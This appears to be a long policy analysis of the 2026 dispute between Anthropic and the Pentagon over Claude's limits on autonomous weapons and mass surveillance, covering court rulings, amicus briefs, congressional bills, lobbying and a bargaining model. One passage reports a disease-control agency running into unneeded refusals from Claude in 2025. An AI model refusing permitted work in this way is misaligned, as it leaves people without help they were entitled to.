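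His remedy is new law and stronger oversight. One objection is that Congress hardly ever passes serious technology laws. He answers, according to TBPN Digest (2026), that the only alternative is a private executive deciding alone, which no government in power will accept. Gantt has a better reply, because it doesn't depend on what governments will accept. He argues that private limits make people feel protected and so reduce the pressure for public ones. He cites the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that exposed domestic surveillance by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s. The public was outraged, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed in 1978.

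The same history shows that electoral accountability can work slowly. Congress acted only after the agencies had spied on Americans in secret, and it amended the act in 2008 after more surveillance came to light. Voters cannot remove officials over a programme they have never heard of. Electoral accountability is therefore a better reason to trust officials with weapons, whose use is harder to hide, than with secret surveillance of voters.

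Voters don't clearly side with the Pentagon on the restrictions. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Someone who holds the electoral view can answer that elected representatives should decide regardless of polls, but it is then hard to claim that Anthropic was defying the people.

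### Declining to buy and punishing

Almost nobody denies that the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic. Ball and Wiblin accept this, Amodei had offered to help with a handover, and the California court treated the government's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed. Thompson suggests that perhaps the dispute should end with the Pentagon replacing Claude in its systems.

The argument from accountability gives much less support to punishing a company for refusing. Even if elected officials should decide how the state uses force, it doesn't follow that they should decide whether a company that refuses their terms can keep its other customers. Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. Smith criticises the administration's "persecution and lawlessness", and Gantt calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power". Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs'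 guardrails from government overreach* describes a letter to Congress in which more than 30 former senior defence officials and technology policy leaders argued that the designation power exists to keep out foreign adversaries, not to penalise American companies for keeping safeguards. Luckey disagrees, and told Axios he would have reacted more forcefully than the Pentagon did.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. A buyer can reasonably tell its contractors which products to leave out of the work it pays for. The designation did roughly that, while Hegseth's post of 27 February went far beyond it. But even the narrower measure officially labels a company a national-security risk, and the D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic could lose a lot of money if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead.

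Judge Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that any company replacing Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a problem for the commentators' rule that a supplier should either sell for every lawful use or not sell, because a supplier has that choice only if the government lets it decline.

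## The view that a supplier's refusal protects the public

Some of Anthropic's supporters think that companies should be free to refuse and that the public is safer when they do. They argue that the maker of a model knows where it fails, that the law has not caught up with what models make possible, and that officials find it harder to abuse power when they need other people's cooperation. These arguments are independent of one another and justify different restrictions.

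### What the maker knows

The ban on autonomous weapons is largely a safety warning, because Amodei doubts the models' reliability. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets without a person, might prove critical too. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

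On this view, Anthropic was setting a safety limit on its product, much as a lift manufacturer limits a lift to eight passengers, rather than making policy, because it had trained Claude and knew more than its customers about how the model goes wrong. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported the company in an amicus brief, an argument that outsiders submit to a court (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). The employees argued that today's AI cannot reliably handle lethal targeting on its own, according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. Their opinion carries some weight because they build similar models, and because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

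A company's warning that its model is unreliable doesn't obviously entitle the company to decide whether the military can use it. The Pentagon tests each model itself before using it, and a commander facing a drone swarm might reasonably prefer an unreliable defence to none.

The argument from reliability may also justify a wider ban than Anthropic wanted. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supports neither side, argues that AI already endangers civilians even when a person approves each strike. Identifying, tracking and killing a target once took days or weeks. The brief contends that AI has cut this to seconds, which is too fast for the checks that the laws of war require. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot"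 (Newsday, 2026), but the brief argues that those humans have no time to decide properly.

Tech Justice Law Project goes too far in claiming that the military can gain this speed only by skipping the checks. Software could save weeks of gathering information without reducing the time spent on checking. Still, Anthropic's restriction allows a person to approve a target in seconds, which offers little protection if the restriction exists because models make mistakes.

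### Records that are lawful to buy

The case for the surveillance restriction starts from Amodei's worry that AI can combine scattered records into a profile of any American. He noted in his statement that the government can buy such records without a warrant.

Suppose an agency buys a file of phone locations from a data broker, a company that collects and sells such records. The file contains no names, only the movements of thousands of phones. One phone is at a certain house at night and at a certain office on weekdays, and the agency can identify its owner from other records for sale that show who lives at the house and works at the office. It then adds purchased web-browsing records and whatever the person has posted in public, and can see where that person worships, which clinics they visit and what political meetings they attend.

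A model can do for every phone in the file what an analyst could do for one suspect. An agency that uses a model this way has mass surveillance, even though it bought everything it used on the open market.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil-liberties groups, show in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that the Pentagon already buys personal data that can be used to track people. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. The company X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold the location data it collected to US military customers. Five parts of the Pentagon, including the National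 Security Agency, have bought access to records that can reveal which websites people visit.

As of March 2026, American law did little to stop government agencies from buying personal data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for some data held by communications companies, but it doesn't cover brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision "narrow" and thinks it doesn't apply to purchases. So the Pentagon can promise to use a model only lawfully and, on its own reading of the law, still make these purchases. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that reading.

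The ACLU and CDT add that officials often keep secret how they interpret the law. For nearly a decade the NSA collected records of virtually every phone call in the United States under a law that covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government had secretly decided that nearly all of them were relevant. People who suspect an agency of watching them have trouble challenging it in court, because the government argues either that they can't show they were targets or that the case would expose state secrets. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government can therefore decide in secret what its own contract means.

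The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, reaches a similar conclusion in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) warns that a language model could also identify the people behind anonymous accounts on a massive scale. It calls a company's own limits "entirely reasonable" until surveillance laws and court oversight improve. The OpenAI and Google employees likewise called developers' limits a vital safeguard where public law is absent. Both arguments treat a company's limits as a stopgap, so they would be much weaker if Congress acted.

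Anthropic's restriction fills only part of the gap in the law, and a company that fills such a gap also ends up choosing whom to protect. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One part of that act lets the government monitor nearly 300,000 foreign targets without individual warrants, and this monitoring also collects the messages of Americans in touch with them. Maddy Batt, a lawyer with Tech Justice Law, objects in the group's *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic's limits would also permit mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States.

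### Power in many hands

A government that wants to do something its citizens would resist usually needs many of them to help. Officers have to pass on orders and clerks compile lists, and any of them might refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. The argument from divided power is that this need for cooperation protects people, and that AI can remove it.

The ACLU and CDT point out that a model can analyze in moments a dataset that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. They are worried about privacy, but the change also removes dozens of people who might object, as Edward Snowden did when he exposed the NSA's collection of phone records while working for one of its contractors.

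According to Briefly's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war*, Amodei said that the armed forces rely on human judgement to avoid violating people's constitutional rights, and he worried about leaving those decisions to AI. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, but if models replace soldiers and clerks, the companies that supply the models may be among the few left able to refuse one.

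Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars who filed a brief for Anthropic, base the same worry on the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. They argue that mass surveillance violates this principle by giving a remote central authority the power to monitor and judge individuals.

A company is a poor replacement for thousands of people who each make up their own minds. Amodei's refusal was one decision by one firm's leadership. Some of the power to refuse is still spread among AI companies' employees, as Google found when its staff protested against Project Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes a letter in which Google and OpenAI employees urged their executives to "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's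 demands. If every capable supplier refused, their executives would have the industry-wide veto that Luckey fears.

Dividing power also has drawbacks. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, criticises them for dwelling on the dangers of centralisation and "basically" dismissing those of decentralisation and weak state capacity. A state that needs every supplier's consent may fail at things its citizens badly want, such as stopping a missile. This objection is stronger against restrictions on weapons than against restrictions on surveillance, because a delay during an attack could kill people, while a few months' delay in profiling the whole population would do little harm.

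### What the supporting briefs defend

In late April, outsiders filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one for the government. Many of the briefs were not about the restrictions, so the count doesn't show overwhelming support for them.

Twenty-two former service secretaries and senior officers supported Anthropic in the California case. Newsday reports that they called the designation "retribution" and said it threatened the rule-of-law principles that had strengthened the armed forces. They also warned that sudden uncertainty about a widely used technology could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk. None of these objections implies that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits. One of the twenty-two was Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when it began StellarWind, a secret warrantless wiretapping programme. The ACLU and CDT cite that programme as a reason not to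 trust the executive branch to decide what is lawful.

The ACLU and CDT defended Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and its right to argue for them without punishment, in a brief that did not address weapons.

FIRE and its partners made the broadest claim, arguing that Claude's safeguards are expressive choices and that the government therefore cannot make Anthropic remove them, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. If they are right, a company does not have to show that its restrictions protect anyone.

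The theologians want a stricter rule on weapons than Anthropic does. They believe that only a human can judge whether an attack is proportionate and spares civilians, and they would reject even "perfectly reliable" autonomous weapons. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026) concedes that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power" over supply-chain risks. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who doubts that contractors should set policy limits, joined that brief.

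Microsoft, a major government contractor, endorsed limits like Anthropic's and described its position as "consistent with the law and broadly supported by American society", which makes the limits sound uncontroversial. The ACLU and CDT think the limits matter because the law doesn't require them.

### Refusals the defenders would dislike

A company that can refuse harmful uses can also refuse beneficial ones. In 2025, a disease-control agency ran into refusals from Claude, although the agency was not planning to spy on anyone. Anthropic fixed that problem, but the right to refuse did not oblige it to.

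The motives behind a refusal are also mixed. Emil Michael accused Anthropic of "brand-building", and a reputation for caution probably helps it sell models and recruit staff. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, Anthropic's ethics look less consistent under scrutiny, because the company agreed in December 2025 to missile and cyber defence and objects only to military work without guardrails "it authored itself". As evidence of sincerity, Amodei cites the several hundred million dollars in revenue that the company gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also put its Pentagon business at risk. A refusal made for publicity would block mass surveillance just as well as one made on principle, but motives matter more for predicting whether the company will still refuse next year.

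Voters can't remove Amodei if they think he is wrong. His defenders can reply that the Pentagon can stop buying from him, and that he published his reasons, whereas the government kept its reading of "relevant" secret for years. That reply is reasonable as long as other suppliers exist.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's supporters would defend a refusal whose politics they disliked. Sam Altman called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) took as a dig at Anthropic. Some activists have already moved toward calling for refusals on political grounds. Bloomberg Government quotes a statement telling Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with "other repressive state agencies", including the immigration services. Cutting off those agencies would look more like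 opposition to an elected president's deportation policy than a warning about a product. If another company refused to help a future president enforce gun laws, many people who cheered Anthropic would be furious.

FIRE has the most consistent answer, because it defends speech "without regard to speakers' political views" and its argument would also apply to that company. The ACLU and CDT rely much more on the danger of surveillance, so they could praise Anthropic's refusal and condemn the other company's without hypocrisy. A person can defend everyone's right to refuse and still think that some refusals harm the public, as most people do with free speech. But this means the right to refuse doesn't guarantee that the public is protected, because that depends on what a company refuses to do.

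The best general reply is that a refusal can only block a use of the supplier's product. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a weapon, but it could not order a strike or start a surveillance programme. According to KVIA, 149 former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". A mistaken refusal usually delays the government and leaves it with a second-best model, while the public may not find out for years that a supplier has wrongly agreed to mass surveillance.

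This reply has a limit, because a supplier that the government cannot replace could do more than restrict its own product. For example, it could withhold its next model until the government changed its policy on chip exports, and a refusal on those terms would amount to a command. Anthropic's two restrictions, by contrast, covered only what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

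## The view that legislatures should decide

Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about which of them should have the final say on a contract. Several legal scholars and policy analysts think neither should, because legislatures should make the rules about war and surveillance instead of leaving them to a contract between a company and an executive agency.

A week before the break, Rozenshtein (2026) made this case in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts each side's main point: Anthropic may choose its customers and terms, and the Pentagon should control how it uses its tools, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell it an F-35 and then pick the missions. If the two can't agree, either can walk away. He objects to letting "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO"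 determine how much AI surveillance and autonomy the country allows.

He thinks it is too easy to side with Anthropic against this administration, so he imagines a more ordinary one in 2029. If xAI refused to support that administration's asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, he argues, the president should be able to drop xAI, and a rule that protects Anthropic's refusals from any consequence would make that harder. He also thinks Anthropic's restrictions seem less obviously right in calmer times. Autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations, and intelligence agencies might need AI to find real threats in public information. Reasonable people disagree about this, and he thinks Congress exists to settle such disagreements.

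### The objection to rule by contract

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks contracts are a poor way to regulate, whatever their terms. Outsiders can rarely read them, and publishing them would not fix their other defects.

A statute would apply to every AI supplier and to any system the Pentagon built for itself, whereas a contract binds only the parties that sign it. Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else. OpenAI's agreement soon proved him at least half right, although OpenAI said it had kept similar limits.

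Contract terms can also change quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated theirs in a few days, and on 2 March Sam Altman posted amendments on X. One said the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the National Security Agency and other defence intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use it. Tillipman attributes the changes to a public backlash, which included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The public probably got better terms this way, but they depended on people being angry at the time, and the next amendment might come when nobody is paying attention.

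A contract term that refers to Pentagon policy can lose its force without any change to the contract, because the Pentagon can change the policy. On a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might feel protected by existing guidelines on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon was content to sign because "we can change the guidelines". OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If a court would enforce that wording, later policy changes would not weaken the term.

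The people these terms are supposed to protect have no part in enforcing them. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to what the government is doing usually has to keep working and claim compensation later. Tillipman thinks many of the AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and include even that dispute process only if the parties wrote it in. Someone an agency has wrongly profiled is not a party to the contract. A statute could give that person a right to sue, though secrecy has made surveillance hard to challenge under existing statutes. A new statute would at least give judges, inspectors and congressional committees a public rule to apply.

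A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) describes gaps in the governance of military AI that "predate this administration and will outlast the present controversy".

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, also wants Congress to set the limits on AI use. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June, he assesses NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies. He thinks the standoff left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set those limits. He recommends that Congress write the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons and the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, and fund independent testing.

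Writing the surveillance ban into law would make it harder for a later president to drop. But it would do little to limit surveillance that the Pentagon already considers lawful. For that, Congress would also have to decide which purchases of personal data and which kinds of analysis are illegal.

### Trading security for lighter rules

A more worrying version of the argument for legislation is that a company whose models the state badly wants might use that position to avoid regulation altogether, including rules unrelated to the armed forces. The public would then be worse off even if the Pentagon and the company agreed on everything.

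In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) describes the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety oversight, because its companies will then get ahead of foreign rivals. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is a bad trade even for security, since leads in AI don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

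His best evidence about the companies is what they told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also cited national security when it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

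Anthropic's submission fits the pattern less well. The company asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warned that developers might move abroad if they could not get enough energy. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would give the state more oversight of Anthropic.

These documents show that companies used security as an argument for lighter rules, but not that the argument changed anyone's mind. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, so the March submissions can't have caused that, though earlier lobbying might have. Abiri also describes how Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help its own developers. Governments may relax rules to win a race, whether or not companies urge them to.

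In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what could stop governments from halting dangerous AI development at a future time when they might want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own models to persuade the public. This is a forecast, and he does not measure the companies' influence so far. He also considers that influence reversible, whereas he thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

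The lobbying figures are large:

- More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. The number had grown by nearly 170% in three years.
- Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.
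- Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).
- Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate that major AI players are putting almost $200 million into super PACs, which are political committees that can spend without limit, for the 2026 elections.

The first figure is a weaker measure of AI companies' lobbying than it seems. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted anyone who reported the subject even once, and software and services companies employed only 30% of these lobbyists. The others worked for industries such as health care, finance and defence, many of which buy AI and might want its makers regulated. Spending also doesn't show what a company asked for. Anthropic's topics included export controls and AI safety standards, and a company can lobby in favour of either.

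A better test is whether the companies got what they wanted. OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and in May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate blocked it in July. According to MeriTalk, negotiators then left a similar measure out of that December's defence bill, even though Trump and leading Republicans in Congress supported it. The companies did better with the president, who issued an executive order in 2025 that Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. There is strong evidence that the companies tried to influence policy, but the evidence that they succeeded is mixed. It looks weakest in Congress, where they lost twice, at least on this issue.

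The companies can reply that they oppose bad regulation and have supported some good regulation. In Illinois, Anthropic backed a bill that would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. OpenAI backed a rival bill that Fortune says would spare frontier developers liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's choice is evidence against the idea that every AI company wants to avoid regulation, while OpenAI's supports Abiri's suspicion. Someone who thinks open-ended liability would drive useful products off the market might judge the two bills differently.

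Anthropic's experience during the year also fits the theory poorly. Its value to the state did not protect it from the blacklisting or the June order on Mythos 5. The government gained more control over the company, but through executive decisions rather than debated legislation.

### What Congress did in 2026

Congress was slow to enter the dispute. Just before the February deadline, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and their counterparts on defence spending urged both sides in a letter to keep talking. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called the letter thoughtful but asked, "Where is Congress?" and noted that the Senate could hold hearings. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, had also called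 on Congress to intervene.

Bills followed, mostly from Democrats. In March Senator Slotkin's office (2026) published an outline of the AI Guardrails Act, which would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for three purposes, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. It would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, protect whistleblowers and restrict some mass surveillance, according to Gizmodo. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the broadest limits. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that her bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons and stop the Pentagon from using AI to surveil Americans. Just Security called the bills that five senators introduced in May and June "one of the first serious congressional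 efforts" to set safeguards for military AI.

The proposals that got furthest are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would have to log failures and near misses, and it could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

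The draft would not enact Anthropic's restrictions. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from existing Pentagon policy that has never had a clear definition. In a June letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked for a firmer requirement that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. Enforcement may also be weak, because the draft relies on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

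On domestic surveillance, where a statute would add most, the draft is less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

The House wrote a sparser bill. Its subcommittee draft included an AI incident-reporting programme, an update of the policy on autonomous systems and a framework for deploying new models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the Senate's version had still not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), combines the defence bill with the year's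 intelligence bill. Neither chamber had passed it by then, so the safeguards in the Senate draft were still proposals.

### Whether Congress is too slow

Sceptics can point out that more than nine months after the break, Congress had not enacted any of these limits, while Anthropic had gone from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2. A law that named particular models or techniques would probably be out of date by the time it passed.

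The Senate draft mostly avoids that problem because it specifies what commanders must be able to do with a weapon and leaves the engineering open. A requirement that an operator can shut a system down makes as much sense for next year's model as for this one. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, so it can regularly correct mistakes. In the bill for 2026, Congress already told senior defence officials to track progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But it is much easier to tell officials to monitor something than to forbid them to do it.

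Partisan division is a more serious obstacle than speed. Most of the bills came from the minority party, and the ones with the strictest limits have the least Republican support. Republicans accepted the Reed-Coons text, which shows that agreement is possible, but that text leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

Legislating through the defence bill also has some of the faults that Rozenshtein finds in contracts. In December 2025, after months of talks, negotiators released a compromise of more than 3,000 pages on a Sunday night, and few members can have read it all before voting. Unlike with a contract, though, anyone could read the result afterwards, and legislators had to vote on it publicly.

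Until Congress acts, both sides can use the argument for legislation. A company can fairly call its own limit on surveillance a stopgap, at least until Congress considers the same use and chooses to allow it.

The Pentagon can more easily defend an "any lawful use" clause if legislators are actually passing laws. If Congress banned a use, the clause would exclude it from every supplier's contract without renegotiation.

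Congress could start with disclosure, which is easier to agree on than prohibition. Rozenshtein suggests requiring reports on how the military uses AI, and drafts in both chambers already contained some form of incident reporting. Legislators would learn what goes wrong even if they can't yet agree on what to forbid.

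## How strong the companies' bargaining position is

Until Congress acts, the limits on military AI depend largely on the terms each supplier can get the government to sign. Those terms last only as long as officials would rather accept them than do without the supplier's model, and that preference can change within months.

### When it pays to accept a condition

Suppose a government can put a value on each of its options. B is the value of the best model and R is the value of the closest rival. C is what the supplier's condition costs the government. S is the cost of switching, which includes testing the rival, rebuilding software around it and retraining staff. The government does better by accepting the condition if:

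B − C > R − S

Suppose the best model is worth 100 to a government and its rival is worth 90, with a switching cost of 15. The best model comes with a condition that lowers its value by 12. Accepting the condition leaves the government with 88, and switching leaves it with 75, so it accepts. It would accept any condition that lowered the value by less than 25, the sum of the best model's lead of 10 and the switching cost of 15.

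If the government switches anyway, its position changes completely. It has already paid the 15 and now has a rival worth 90 with no condition attached. The old supplier's offer is worth only 88, even if going back is free. If going back costs another 15, the offer is worth 73. But suppose the old supplier then brings out a new model worth 120:

| Situation | Best model, with its condition | Rival, with no condition | Better choice |
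|---|---|---|---|
| Before switching | 100 − 12 = 88 | 90 − 15 = 75 | Accept the condition |
| After switching | 100 − 12 − 15 = 73 | 90 | Stay with the rival |
| After a new model worth 120 | 120 − 12 − 15 = 93 | 90 | Return to the old supplier |

A supplier loses its leverage once its customer has paid to leave, and regains it by building a large enough lead. With these numbers, the new model has to be worth more than 117.

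A government that plans several years ahead might switch sooner. If the values in the example recur every year, the rival without a condition is worth 2 more a year, so the government would take seven and a half years to break even on the switch. No AI model has kept its rank for nearly that long. But if the condition reduced the model's value by 20 a year, the government would break even in 18 months.

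The condition's cost is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, which would make the direct cost of Anthropic's two restrictions close to zero. Its officials were more worried about letting suppliers set limits at all. If accepting one supplier's condition encouraged three others to demand conditions that also cost 12 each, the total would be 48, and the government in the example should refuse. It might also want to show the other suppliers that it will penalise those who refuse its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them, and whatever the motive, other suppliers could see how Anthropic was treated.

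This flexibility is also a weakness, because a large enough C can explain any refusal after the fact. The calculation is more useful for predicting the effect of a change, such as the customer finishing its switch or a much better model appearing, both of which happened in 2026.

### What the company can lose

A company weighs what a condition is worth to it, as a matter of principle or for its reputation, against what it expects to lose by insisting on it.

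Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the government could cost it much more than that in lost business. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures against it stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion fall would be twenty times the agreement's maximum value per year.

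The company made these forecasts while asking a court for protection, so it had a reason to make them large. But there was some evidence of real harm. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported in early March that some military contractors were already cutting ties. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

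The courts disagreed about how serious the harm was. The California judge thought the measures threatened to cripple the company. The D.C. Circuit had evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but in April it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It weighed that harm against interference with military procurement during a war, and it was reviewing only one designation, while the California case covered the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

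Anthropic knew about the threat of designation when it refused on 26 February. It might have valued the restrictions very highly or expected the courts to block the worst measures. But even a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the agreement could pay. A company that cared only about money would probably have given in.

A supplier has a financial reason to give in to a government's threat only if it expects that to end the threat. In February, Hegseth offered to drop the threatened measures if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. But the government later argued in court that the company might secretly alter a model to suit its own moral and policy judgements, whatever the contract said. The judge took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms on 27 February.

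The government's decision also cost other companies money. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products containing Claude to keep their Pentagon contracts. Officials who ignore such costs will switch suppliers too readily, at least until the contractors pass those costs on to the government.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February Anthropic seemed to have a strong bargaining position. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and until shortly before the break classified systems used no other company's models. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported in early March that the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the president ordered the ban. The military probably couldn't replace Claude quickly.

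But the Pentagon never had to go without Claude, because it had six months to phase it out and could keep running the installed models. It had to pay to change systems, but it avoided the much greater harm of losing the tool during a war.

Economists call it hold-up when one party takes advantage of a committed partner's dependence to demand better terms. Anthropic could have tried this by refusing to help with the handover, but it offered to help. Its two restrictions also dated from the start of its work for the Pentagon, before anyone there depended on Claude, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked for new terms.

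Hegseth's other claim in February, that he had many vendors to choose from, soon looked accurate. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's deal, announced within hours of the blacklisting, covered the military's classified networks. Switching suppliers would not free the Pentagon from Anthropic's condition if every capable supplier insisted on it. In the invented example, the rival would then be worth 63 after the switch, compared with 88 for staying. OpenAI did keep some limits, but they probably restricted the Pentagon less than Anthropic's, because officials could define the key terms.

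The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic. On 31 August it announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that the work on Maven, the intelligence platform that Palantir runs, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

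On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but the work overran because Claude was part of several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The withdrawal took seven months, which is slow for an AI company's customer but fast for a defence ministry. Anthropic expected its lead in finding software flaws to last about as long.

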